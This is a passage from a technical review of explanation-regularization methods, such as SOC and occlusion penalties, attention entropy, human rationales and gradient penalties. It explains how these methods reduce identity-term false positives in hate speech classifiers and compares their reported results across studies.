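Penalizing the names of only some groups could also make a classifier less fair by widening differences in how well it detects hate against each group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent language models on hateful sentences in which only the group changed. All four were accurate overall, but they missed hate against some groups that they caught against others. Changing the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the sentence templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

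For other languages, the easiest option is to translate an English list. Attanasio and colleagues did this for Italian with Google Translate, keeping both masculine and feminine forms. The SOC penalty with the translated list lowered F1 on real tweets slightly, from 83.6 to 81.7. They conclude that simple translation is not an option, but their evidence is weak. Every version of BERT had an AUC below 50% on the artificial Italian sentences, so the test was hardly able to show which was less biased. On another measure, F1 averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, the translated list did better than no penalty.

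Informal spelling also makes it harder to match words against a list. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. Spelling in these posts is often inconsistent, partly because people write Hindi words in Latin letters in different ways, so a list would need many versions of each word.

### Penalizing narrow attention

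Attanasio and colleagues proposed entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), which needs no word list. They reason that a model has probably memorized a word if it represents the word without drawing much on the rest of the sentence. Their extra loss term encourages the model to draw on more of the sentence for every word.

At each layer, EAR averages BERT's sets of attention weights to get a′(i, j), the average weight that position i gives to position j, and then normalizes the result again:

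a(i, j) = exp(a′(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(a′(i, m))

The entropy of these weights measures how widely they are spread:

H(i) = −Σⱼ a(i, j) log a(i, j)

Finally, EAR averages H(i) over all positions in the text, adds up the averages for all the layers and subtracts the total from the loss:

loss = classification loss − α Σ (average entropy at each layer)

Training therefore rewards high entropy. In a text with four positions, a position that attends only to itself has an entropy of 1.27, and one that attends evenly to all four has an entropy of 1.39. The difference is small because the second normalization flattens the weights. With 30 positions, the two values are 3.37 and 3.40.

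EAR is much cheaper than the SOC penalty. Ten training runs took an average of 22 hours, compared with 72 hours for SOC and 7 hours for ordinary BERT. It also did well in the original tests, which used the two misogyny datasets and a set of English tweets about various groups:

| Dataset | Measure | BERT | SOC penalty | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | AUC, artificial sentences | 71.0 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
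| | F1, real tweets | 70.2 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Misogyny, Italian | AUC, artificial sentences | 47.3 | 45.5 | 48.6 |
| | F1, real tweets | 83.6 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Various groups, English | AUC, artificial sentences | 69.4 | 56.2 | 74.3 |
| | F1, real tweets | 70.1 | 86.2 | 91.9 |

The English misogyny result is the most convincing, because EAR reduced bias there without making detection worse. The F1 of 91.9 in the last row is lower than the roughly 94 a classifier would score by flagging every tweet, since 88% of the tweets in that dataset are hateful.

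Wang and colleagues later tested EAR on Civil Comments, under the name "attention entropy", and got mixed results. The table shows BERT's results without and with EAR. Accuracy is a percentage, and the other results are in percentage points. Each gap is the sum of the distances between each group's error rate and the average.

| Measure | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.38 → 79.15 | 88.05 → 87.67 | 85.93 → 84.93 |
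| Change in probability when the group is swapped | 3.17 → 2.95 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 1.27 → 1.58 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.03 → 0.10 | 5.77 → 4.99 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 10.04 → 11.71 | 11.98 → 7.11 | 30.90 → 26.52 |

Wang and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, and versions of both BERT and RoBERTa trained on all three kinds of comments together. In 10 of these 12 comparisons on Civil Comments, EAR made the models more sensitive to swapping the group. It made them less sensitive in one and made no difference in the other, and many of the changes were small. None of the other established methods improved every measure either, but adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped cut BERT's sensitivity for race from 3.17 to 0.50.

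One explanation is that EAR changes how much of the sentence goes into the representation of "gay" but doesn't stop the model from raising the toxicity score whenever that representation appears. The two studies also measured different things. Attanasio and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones about the same group, while Wang and colleagues compared how classifiers treated different groups.

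Entropy may still help find candidates for a list. Attanasio and colleagues ran ordinary classifiers on their training data and looked for the words with the lowest average entropy. In the English misogyny tweets, these included "girls", "shut", "stupid", "trying" and several obscenities. The method found trigger words that nobody would put on a list of identity terms. But it doesn't distinguish misleading words from good evidence, so a person still has to choose which words to penalize. Attanasio and colleagues also warn against treating such lists as complete.

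### Asking people which words should count

A fixed list treats a word the same way in every sentence. Alternatively, people can mark the words that justify each post's label, which are called rationales. Liu and Avci suggested using rationales to penalize attributions to all unmarked words, but most work on hate speech has used them to train attention instead.

Mathew and colleagues had crowd workers label 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. For each of the 11,415 hateful or offensive posts, two or three people then marked the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post on average. They often marked identity terms. "White" was one of the three content words they marked most in offensive posts, but Kennedy and colleagues' penalty would push its contribution towards zero.

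Mathew and colleagues turned the marks into a target for BERT's attention. If m(i) is the share of annotators who marked word i, the target is

target(i) = exp(m(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(m(j)/τ)

where a smaller τ concentrates the target on the marked words. In normal posts, every word gets the same target. The extra loss term grows as the attention that BERT uses for its decision departs from the target. "White" can therefore have a high target in an offensive post and an ordinary one in a harmless post, which is impossible with a fixed target of zero.

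In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used a similar loss, called supervised rational attention (SRA), on a single set of BERT's attention weights. They compared it with Mathew and colleagues' method and with masked rationale prediction, which trains BERT first to predict hidden human marks and then to classify posts.

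In the table, overlap is an F1 score for how well the words with the most attention match the words people marked. The other columns are AUCs, where "toxic" means hateful or offensive. Each AUC combines the results for ten groups, giving the most weight to those with the worst results.

| Method | Overlap with human marks | Toxic vs. normal posts, same group | Normal posts about a group vs. other toxic posts | Toxic posts about a group vs. other normal posts |
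|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.497 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Mathew and colleagues | 0.411 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.504 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| SRA | 0.651 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

Matching the human marks more closely did not reliably reduce bias. SRA overlapped with the marks by far the most, but it was worse than ordinary BERT at separating toxic from normal posts about the same group. Its AUC for normal posts about a group, which falls when a classifier wrongly flags such posts, was hardly better than ordinary BERT's. Mathew and colleagues' method reduced bias on all three measures even though it overlapped with the marks less than ordinary BERT did.

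This may be because Eilertsen and colleagues applied their extra loss only to hateful and offensive posts. Annotators often mark identity terms in those posts, so the loss can teach the model to attend to these terms, but it doesn't teach the model to attend to them less in harmless posts. Mathew and colleagues partly correct for this by setting equal attention targets for the words in normal posts. Nobody in these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by adding normal posts to SRA's loss.

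People also disagree about which words to mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 for the marks in Mathew and colleagues' data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.62 for a set of Brazilian Instagram comments marked by two experts. More guidance can raise agreement. The annotators of *X-MuTeST* (2026), a dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English, initially agreed 61–80% of the time, and they agreed more often after further training and a second round of marking.

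Researchers therefore have to decide how to combine the marks. Muscato and colleagues trained SRA on words that most annotators had marked, on words that any annotator had marked, and on graded scores that preserved the disagreement. Training on the majority's words gave a classification F1 of 0.682 and an overlap of 0.651 with the majority's marks. Training on any annotator's words gave 0.662 and 0.612, and training on graded scores gave 0.673 and 0.681. Graded scores thus kept more information, with an F1 only 0.009 lower than the majority's words gave, but Muscato and colleagues did not measure bias against groups in this comparison.

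Rationales take far more work than a list, because someone has to read and mark thousands of posts. They are most useful when a word is evidence in one sentence and harmless in another. A list is reasonable for words like "gay" that should count for little by themselves, as long as it covers the relevant groups and spellings.

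## Adding the penalty to the training loss

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. For one labelled sentence, the ordinary loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p(correct label), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This is close to 0 when the model is confidently right and grows without limit as it becomes confidently wrong. Explanation regularization adds a second term:

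loss = −log p(correct label) + α Σ (φ(w) − t(w))²

The sum runs over the penalized words w in the sentence. φ(w) is the word's attribution, t(w) is the target for that attribution, and α is the penalty strength. A sentence without penalized words gets only the ordinary loss.

### Three versions of the penalty

Ross and colleagues penalize squared input gradients. Their loss for one training example is

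loss = −log p(correct label) + α Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

Here x_d is one input number, such as the brightness of a pixel, and p_k is the probability of class k. A_d is 1 if someone has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages large weights θ and is unrelated to explanations. The marks can differ between examples, and most examples can have none.

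With two classes, the gradient in this penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the raw score, where p is the probability of hate speech, so it is zero when the model is undecided (p = 0.5). In the invented scorer, the squared gradient for the group word is 0.24 in the neutral sentence, where p is 0.62, and 7.4 in the insulting one, where p is 0.95. The penalty would therefore act mostly on the sentence that the scorer already gets right. The scorer could also reduce the penalty by becoming less certain, without relying less on the word.

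Liu and Avci penalize the squared distance between a word's integrated gradients and a target:

loss = −log p(correct label) + α Σ (IG(w) − t(w))²

The target is 0 for identity terms. In a separate experiment, they listed toxic words instead and set the target to 1.

Kennedy and colleagues penalize the squared SOC scores of the listed words, with a target of 0:

loss = −log p(correct label) + α Σ SOC(w)²

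They also tried plain occlusion in place of SOC.

| | Ross and colleagues | Liu and Avci | Kennedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | SOC or occlusion |
| Output it explains | Sum of log probabilities | Probability of "toxic" | Raw score for hate |
| Penalized inputs | Marked for each example | Listed words | Listed words |
| Target | 0 | 0 for identity terms, 1 for toxic words | 0 |
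| Strength α | 1,000 in most experiments | 1,000,000 for identity terms, 100,000 for toxic words | 0.1 or 1 |

The penalty strengths are not directly comparable because the attributions have different scales. A contribution of 2 to a raw score squares to 4, whereas the average attribution of "gay" in Liu and Avci's ordinary classifier was 0.272, which squares to only 0.07. Even so, their penalty is strong enough to nearly forbid the word from contributing. At α = 1,000,000, an attribution of just 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, as much as giving the correct label a probability of 37%.

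Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) still use the squared penalty in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, but they apply it to concepts inside a model instead of words in its input. They measure how much the output depends on a particular direction in the model's representation, the vector of activations at a chosen layer, and add the average square of that number to the loss. They treat this as an approximation to minimizing the ordinary loss while keeping the dependence below some limit, and note that a penalty of finite strength may not enforce the limit exactly.

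### Why the target is usually zero

Ross and colleagues chose to make the gradients of irrelevant inputs small rather than make those of relevant inputs large, for two reasons. First, in many models, even a relevant input should have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, because a small change to that input should not alter the answer. Second, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant input's gradient should be, whereas an irrelevant input's gradient should be zero.

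Integrated gradients make a nonzero target easier to set because a comment's attributions add up to the change in its toxicity probability. An attribution of 1 therefore means that one word accounts for the whole change from 0 to 1. But two toxic words in the same comment cannot both reach 1 unless other words have negative attributions, so the target mainly serves to push their attributions up. Liu and Avci found the target most useful when they trained the classifier on only 1% or 5% of the training comments.

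*ToxiTrace* (2026), which describes a toxicity detector for Chinese, does both by raising the gradients of toxic words and suppressing those of other words during training. One loss term compares the gradients of the two groups, so the method doesn't need a target size for either. But the comparison doesn't constrain their absolute sizes, so the method needs a second term to control them. The aim is also different, since the detector has to identify the toxic part of a sentence as well as classify the sentence.

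### The original demonstrations

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on problems where they knew which inputs were misleading. One was Decoy MNIST, their name for the digits with gray squares. A training square's brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit, so it ranged from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. Their network had two hidden layers and classified 96% of test images correctly when trained and tested on ordinary digits. The squares reduced this to 55%, and penalizing the gradients for the pixels in the squares restored the original accuracy.

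They also used images of 5 × 5 colored pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Ordinary training always led the network to the corner rule. When the researchers penalized reliance on the corners, the network learned the top-row rule instead.

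In a wide range of settings between these extremes, the network used both rules, so a penalty can reduce reliance on an input without ending it. Switching the network completely took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. But 50 were enough if every batch (the small group of examples that training processes at one time) included some of them. Including marked examples in every batch might also help with identity terms that are rare in the training data.

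In a third test, the researchers combined measurements of flowers with measurements of breast tumors, so that a network could use either to predict the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalized reliance on the flower measurements in training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In all three problems, the network has another good rule to switch to, but hate speech data may not provide one. If a classifier has too few examples to learn what makes a sentence about Muslims hateful, a penalty on "Muslim" removes its shortcut without giving it a better rule.

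Ross and colleagues also proposed a way to find misleading inputs without marking them by hand. They train a model, penalize reliance on the inputs with the largest gradients, train again and repeat, which produces several models that rely on different inputs. An expert then picks the one that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits with gray squares, one round restored normal accuracy, but in some later rounds the network used the squares again.

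Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, automate the choice of which words to penalize within a single training run. In each review, they flag the quarter of the words with the largest attributions and penalize the squares of those attributions with a strength of 0.1. They train on three kinds of text and test on a fourth. When the fourth was tweets, F1 was 0.244 lower than on the training sources, compared with 0.261 lower when they chose the words at random. Results varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the benefit is uncertain. For hate speech, the method also risks penalizing slurs that the classifier should use, because the words with the largest attributions will often be slurs.

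### One training step by hand

We can use the invented scorer again to see how the penalty changes the weights. The weight of the group word by itself, a, starts at 2.0, and the weight of its combination with an insult, c, starts at 1.0. We set α to 0.1.

For each weight, training computes the gradient of the loss, then moves the weight in the opposite direction. In any sentence with a group word, the gradient of the ordinary loss on a is p − y, where y is 1 if the sentence is hateful and 0 if it is harmless. The neutral sentence has p = 0.62 and y = 0, so this gradient is 0.62. The occlusion score of the group word in this sentence is a, so the penalty is 0.1 × a² and its gradient is 0.2 × a = 0.40. The two gradients add up to 1.02, so a step size of 0.1 would lower a from 2.0 to 1.90. Without the penalty, a would fall only to 1.94.

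In the insulting sentence, p is 0.95 and y is 1, so the ordinary loss has a gradient of −0.05 on both a and c. The occlusion score is a + c = 3.0, and its penalty has a gradient of 2 × 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.60 on both weights. The SOC score is a + 0.1c = 2.1, so its penalty has a gradient of 0.42 on a but only 0.04 on c.

| Gradient from | Neutral: on a | Neutral: on c | Insulting: on a | Insulting: on c |
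|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Occlusion penalty | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SOC penalty | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

On the insulting sentence, the occlusion penalty outweighs the ordinary loss twelve to one and quickly weakens the combination. The SOC penalty on c is about as large as the ordinary gradient but pushes in the opposite direction, so the two nearly cancel.

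The ordinary loss lowers a on the neutral sentence but raises it on hateful sentences without an insult, so the scorer can still need a penalty. Each of these hateful sentences has a gradient of 0.62 − 1 = −0.38. If 62% of the training sentences with a group word and no insult are hateful, the two effects cancel and a stays at 2.0. If training counts every hateful sentence ten times, as Kennedy and colleagues did, the effects cancel when only 14% of those sentences are hateful.

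The penalty breaks this balance. Suppose that 62% of such sentences are hateful, each sentence counts once, and only *a* can change. The table shows the value *a* settles at with an occlusion penalty.

| Strength α | Final a | Score of the neutral sentence | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.35 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | −0.40 | no |
| 1 | 0.20 | −1.30 | no |

At α = 0.1 the false positive is gone, although the word keeps about half of its original weight. But the scorer now misses every hateful sentence that has a group word and no insult, because it has no other way to detect them. BERT can use other evidence in the sentence, and the penalty works well only if it finds some.

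The table also shows that a squared penalty never reduces the attribution a to exactly zero, because its gradient shrinks along with a. A penalty on the absolute value of a has a constant gradient, α, so it can reduce a to zero. In this example, any α above 0.44 would be enough. Wang and colleagues use penalties that do not square the attribution, while Ross and colleagues only suggest such penalties for future work.

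### Choosing the penalty strength

Researchers usually choose a setting like α by training several models with different values of α and keeping the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. If these examples share the bias of the training data, the comparison favors a penalty that is too weak.

Ross and colleagues recommend increasing α until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size. On the digits with gray squares, this gave the highest test accuracy, and changing α by a factor of ten made little difference. When α was far too high, the ordinary loss no longer mattered and the network did no better than guessing.

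The rule requires no unbiased data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), which uses a different fairness penalty, suggests a similar starting point: train a model without the penalty, then divide its loss by the size the penalty would have. For the invented scorer, the ordinary losses on the neutral and insulting sentences are 0.97 and 0.05, and the squared occlusion scores are 4 and 9. The ratio is 1.02/13, or about 0.08, close to the 0.1 used above.

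But equal sizes do not guarantee a fair classifier, and the rule is not directly connected to false positives. Measuring false positives on separate data is better, if suitable data exist.

Liu and Avci chose α by F1 on validation comments from the same biased source as the training data. They tried powers of ten from 1 to 100 million and still selected a strong penalty, possibly because most toxic comments contain plenty of other evidence, so the penalty did little harm to the classifier's performance. Little harm would be less likely on Gab or Stormfront, where many hateful posts contain no slurs. Kennedy and colleagues reported results for two strengths, 0.1 and 1, which shows the effect of a stronger penalty. But they used F1 on validation data to decide when to stop training, so data with the same bias may have affected their models too.

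Wang and colleagues included fairness in the choice. For each α, they took the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus unfairness on the validation data:

score = 2 × accuracy × (100 − unfairness) / (accuracy + 100 − unfairness)

The result depends on how unfairness is measured. For comments about race, their ordinary BERT classifier has an accuracy of 78.38 and a sensitivity to swapping the group of 3.17, which gives it a score of 86.6. The version that also trained on group-swapped copies has an accuracy of 76.83 and a sensitivity of 0.50, which gives it 86.7. The scores are nearly equal, even though the second classifier is about one-sixth as sensitive to the group. Near these values, a point of accuracy counts about one and a half times as much as a point of unfairness. If unfairness is measured by gaps in error rates, it affects the choice much more, because those gaps are often 10 points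 or more.

Wang and colleagues think they got better results than an earlier study by Dimanov and others because they chose α this way, whereas the earlier study used accuracy alone. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 for most attributions but only 0.002 to 0.01 for occlusion, which was more sensitive to α. A value that works for one attribution may therefore not work for another.

### Derivatives of derivatives

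A penalty on gradients complicates training. The model first computes its output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, ∂f/∂x. Reducing the penalty requires the derivative of this gradient with respect to each weight θ, ∂²f/∂θ∂x. A second backward pass, through the calculations of the first, computes this derivative. This is called double backpropagation.

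Many networks also contain ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Suppose a ReLU computes max(0, θx + b). Its gradient with respect to x is θ when θx + b is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a tiny change in b can make the penalty jump from θ² to 0. Training normally needs a loss that changes smoothly, but Etmann (2019) analyzed these jumps in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* and concluded that they are not a big problem in practice.

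Liu and Avci treated the embeddings as constants when they computed the penalty's effect on the weights. The penalty could therefore change the layers that process the embedding of "gay" but not the embedding itself. They said that second derivatives for the whole embedding table are slow to compute, and that differentiating through the path from the baseline to the input would break the properties that justify integrated gradients. The ordinary loss still updated the embeddings, which then adapted to the changed layers. The embeddings closest to that of "gay" belonged to swear words in the ordinary classifier, but with the penalty the closest was the padding token, which fills up short comments.

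Occlusion and SOC need only ordinary backward passes, because they are differences between outputs. Wang and colleagues simplified occlusion by masking all the identity terms in a comment together, which takes only one extra run. But terms with opposite effects can then cancel, so a comment may have a low penalty even if the model relies on two of its words.

### Splitting the output into two parts

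Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid second derivatives in another way. They use contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of inputs through the network and splits the score at each layer:

score = β + γ

β is the part that comes from the chosen inputs, and γ is everything else. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and a target. Because β can belong to several inputs at once, researchers can also penalize or encourage combinations.

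They compared penalties on the digits with gray squares and on a second set, in which each digit had its own color in training and the colors were inverted in testing. A single pixel reveals the color but not the shape, so for the colored digits they penalized the contributions of single pixels. They also tested expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The table shows test accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 10%.

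| Penalty | Gray squares | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| Input gradients | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8 | 10.0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2 | 31.0 |

Every penalty worked when the misleading information was in separate pixels from the rest of the image. When the same pixels carried both the misleading color and the shape, gradient penalties failed and contextual decomposition helped only somewhat. Identity terms are in between, since they are as easy to locate as the separate pixels, but the classifier still needs them.

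The method also worked on text. Rieger and colleagues altered film reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive training sentences and "he" only in negative ones. The two words occurred in about 2% of the sentences. On test sentences with these pronouns, the penalty raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%.

In another experiment, they raised the importance of a sensitive feature instead of lowering it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, an ordinary model for predicting reoffending wrongly classed 47% of the black defendants and 22% of the white ones as high-risk. Hiding race from the model changed these rates only to 44% and 23%. Training it to give more importance to race and its combinations with other features lowered them to 39% and 20%. They suggest that the model needed race to interpret other features, such as age, that are distributed differently in the two groups. Setting the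 target importance to zero is therefore not always the fairest choice.

Contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes expected gradients, warns that this requirement may make the method difficult or impossible to use on networks with attention. BERT and today's chatbots use attention, so SOC and occlusion are easier to apply to them.

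### Correcting a finished model, and what it costs

The penalty can also be added after a model has been trained. Liu and Avci took a finished toxicity classifier and trained it with the penalty for two more passes through the data. This worked nearly as well as training with the penalty from scratch for ten passes. It is useful when the original training took a lot of compute, as it does for language models.

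This extra training still needs the ordinary loss. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) corrects already trained image classifiers by raising the attributions of the object in a picture and lowering those of the background. With the attribution terms alone, the explanations looked right but accuracy dropped severely. The method therefore adds a loss term that keeps the new model's answers close to the original's. For a toxicity classifier, human labels may be better, since staying close to the original answers would also preserve the original model's false positives.

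The extra computing time depends mainly on the attribution method. The table includes timings from Purohit and colleagues, who repeated Kennedy and colleagues' experiments on an older graphics card. Liu and Avci's times are for the whole training run, and the others are for one pass through the data.

| Penalty | Source | Without penalty | With penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Rieger and colleagues | 4.7 s | 11.2 s | 2.4 |
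| Contextual decomposition | Rieger and colleagues | 4.7 s | 17.1 s | 3.6 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | Liu and Avci | 1 min | 6 min | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | Liu and Avci | 1 min | 30 min | 30 |
| Occlusion | Kennedy and colleagues | 5.0 min | 12.6 min | 2.5 |
| SOC | Kennedy and colleagues | 5.0 min | 19.6 min | 3.9 |
| Occlusion | Purohit and colleagues | 15.2 min | 21.1 min | 1.4 |
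| SOC | Purohit and colleagues | 15.2 min | 24.6 min | 1.6 |

The ratios come from different models and data, so small differences between them mean little. Even the same SOC penalty multiplied training time by 3.9 on one card and 1.6 on another. For a classifier of BERT's size, all of these increases are manageable.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for larger models. Wang and colleagues needed 102 GB just to compute integrated gradients for one comment with Qwen3-4B, compared with 20 GB for plain gradients and 16 GB for occlusion. In their training experiments, they used integrated gradients only on BERT and only for comments about race.

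## What the penalty achieved in toxicity and hate speech classifiers

A useful penalty makes a classifier flag fewer harmless sentences about groups without making it miss more abuse. The measured gains are largest on artificial test sentences, smaller on news articles, and smallest on text from the website that supplied the training data.

### Artificial sentences and real comments

Liu and Avci trained a toxicity classifier on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, 9.7% of them toxic, and tested it on another 31,866. They compared their penalty with word removal and with example weighting, which multiplied the loss by ten for every comment containing an identity term.

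The penalty lowered the toxicity probability of "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141 and raised that of "I am straight" from 0.085 to 0.144, so the two probabilities ended up almost equal.

For a broader test, they put identity terms into templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" (harmless) and "You are a moronic ___" (toxic). They then measured how much the false positive rate differed between terms:

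false positive gap = Σ |false positive rate for one term − overall false positive rate|

The sum is over all identity terms, and the false negative gap is calculated the same way. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Method | AUC, templates | False positive gap, templates | False negative gap, templates | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
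| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Example weighting | 85.0 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| Word removal | 93.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 60.7 | 52.8 |
| Penalty | 95.2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 75.2 | 69.7 |
| Penalty added to a finished model | 92.5 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The penalty almost eliminated the gaps, meaning the classifier treated the identity terms nearly alike. But a classifier that flagged every sentence would also have a gap of zero. Word removal always gives a gap of exactly zero, because it replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so sentences that differ only in that term become identical.

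Word removal raised AUC on the templates by 4.5 points but lowered F1 on real comments by 12 points, which also exposes a weakness of the templates. The toxic templates contain words like "hate", "moronic" and "disgusting", so a classifier can recognize them without knowing which group they mention. The test would not show whether a penalty had made the classifier worse at recognizing hostile claims that contain no insult. Liu and Avci add that templates may reflect the biases of the people who write them.

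AUC measures only whether toxic sentences score higher than harmless ones. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because if the same score is right more often for one group than for another, a website that applies one threshold to everybody will still treat the groups differently.

On real comments, the improvement was much smaller. Out of every 1,000 comments with identity terms, the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 11 and missed 57 toxic ones. With the penalty, it wrongly flagged 8 and missed 58. With word removal, it also wrongly flagged 8, but it missed 81. With example weighting, it wrongly flagged 12 and missed 55.

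The rise in overall F1 from 72.8 to 75.2 is surprising, since constraining a model usually lowers its performance somewhat. Liu and Avci think the penalty made the classifier more robust. But F1 rose by only 0.5 points on comments with identity terms, so most of the gain must have come from comments without them, which the penalty did not directly affect. Some of the gain may be due to tuning, because Liu and Avci chose the penalty strength by F1, and the ordinary classifier had no such setting. It is safer to conclude that the penalty did not harm detection than that it improved it.

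### News articles and forum posts

Kennedy and colleagues used real text, their New York Times articles, to test for false positives. They used all 12,500 articles for the classifier trained on Gab, but only 5,000 for the one trained on Stormfront, because its word list was shorter. Accuracy on the articles is the percentage of them that the classifier did not flag. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

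| Method | F1, Gab | Accuracy on articles, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | Accuracy on articles, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
| Word removal | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
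| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty cut the share of articles wrongly flagged from 22% to 10%. Word removal did the same, but its F1 was 3.2 points lower. With ten runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the penalty's advantage is probably real. The weaker SOC penalty gave the best F1, but its small lead over ordinary BERT could be chance, and it removed only about a quarter of the false positives.

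The Stormfront model started with fewer false positives. The stronger SOC penalty reduced them from 7.7% to 4.6%, while word removal hardly changed them.

Kennedy and colleagues also report precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags). For the Gab test set, which has 372 hateful posts and 1,214 harmless ones, the averages imply roughly these numbers:

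| Method | Hateful Gab posts caught | Harmless Gab posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 249 | 107 |
| Word removal | 224 | 107 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 259 | 169 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 257 | 109 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 258 | 143 |

Word removal made the classifier miss more hateful posts, as expected, but the penalties did not. The occlusion penalty and the stronger SOC penalty made it flag more harmless Gab posts, though fewer news articles. The invented scorer, by contrast, missed attacks on groups under an occlusion penalty. BERT evidently relied on other signs of hate, some of them unreliable.

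The tenfold weight on hateful posts may explain this, since it still strongly pushed the model to detect them some other way once it could no longer react to "black". The words with the highest SOC scores after training with the penalty included "bastard", "poisoned" and "infection", which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned from the context of identity terms. But the list also included "alive" and "ought", which are more likely to be new trigger words.

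Attanasio and colleagues report a similar error on the tweet "GIRL, YOU'RE HYSTERICAL. I AM DANCING SO HAPPY FOR TODAY". Ordinary BERT correctly classified it as harmless, but BERT with the SOC penalty flagged it as misogynous. The penalized words included "woman" and "women" but not "girl".

The penalty had mixed effects when classifiers were tested on a different forum from the one they were trained on. When Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the stronger SOC penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2, about as much as word removal did. When they trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, it raised F1 from 53.8 to 56.8, slightly more than word removal did.

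### Repeating the experiments

Purohit and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code and news articles, using the weaker SOC penalty on Gab and the stronger one on Stormfront.

| Method | F1, Gab | Accuracy on articles, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | Accuracy on articles, Stormfront model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 70.5 ± 4.7 | 56.5 ± 1.7 | 91.9 ± 2.6 |
| Word removal | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4 ± 3.2 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 93.5 ± 3.2 |
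| Occlusion penalty | 56.5 ± 7.2 | 90.2 ± 1.1 | 55.2 ± 3.4 | 92.6 ± 4.7 |
| SOC penalty | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 74.6 ± 5.7 | 56.9 ± 4.5 | 90.9 ± 2.8 |

On Gab, every method had a lower F1 than in the original, but the penalties changed the results in the same direction. SOC improved both measures by about 4 points, and occlusion greatly reduced false positives but lowered F1 somewhat.

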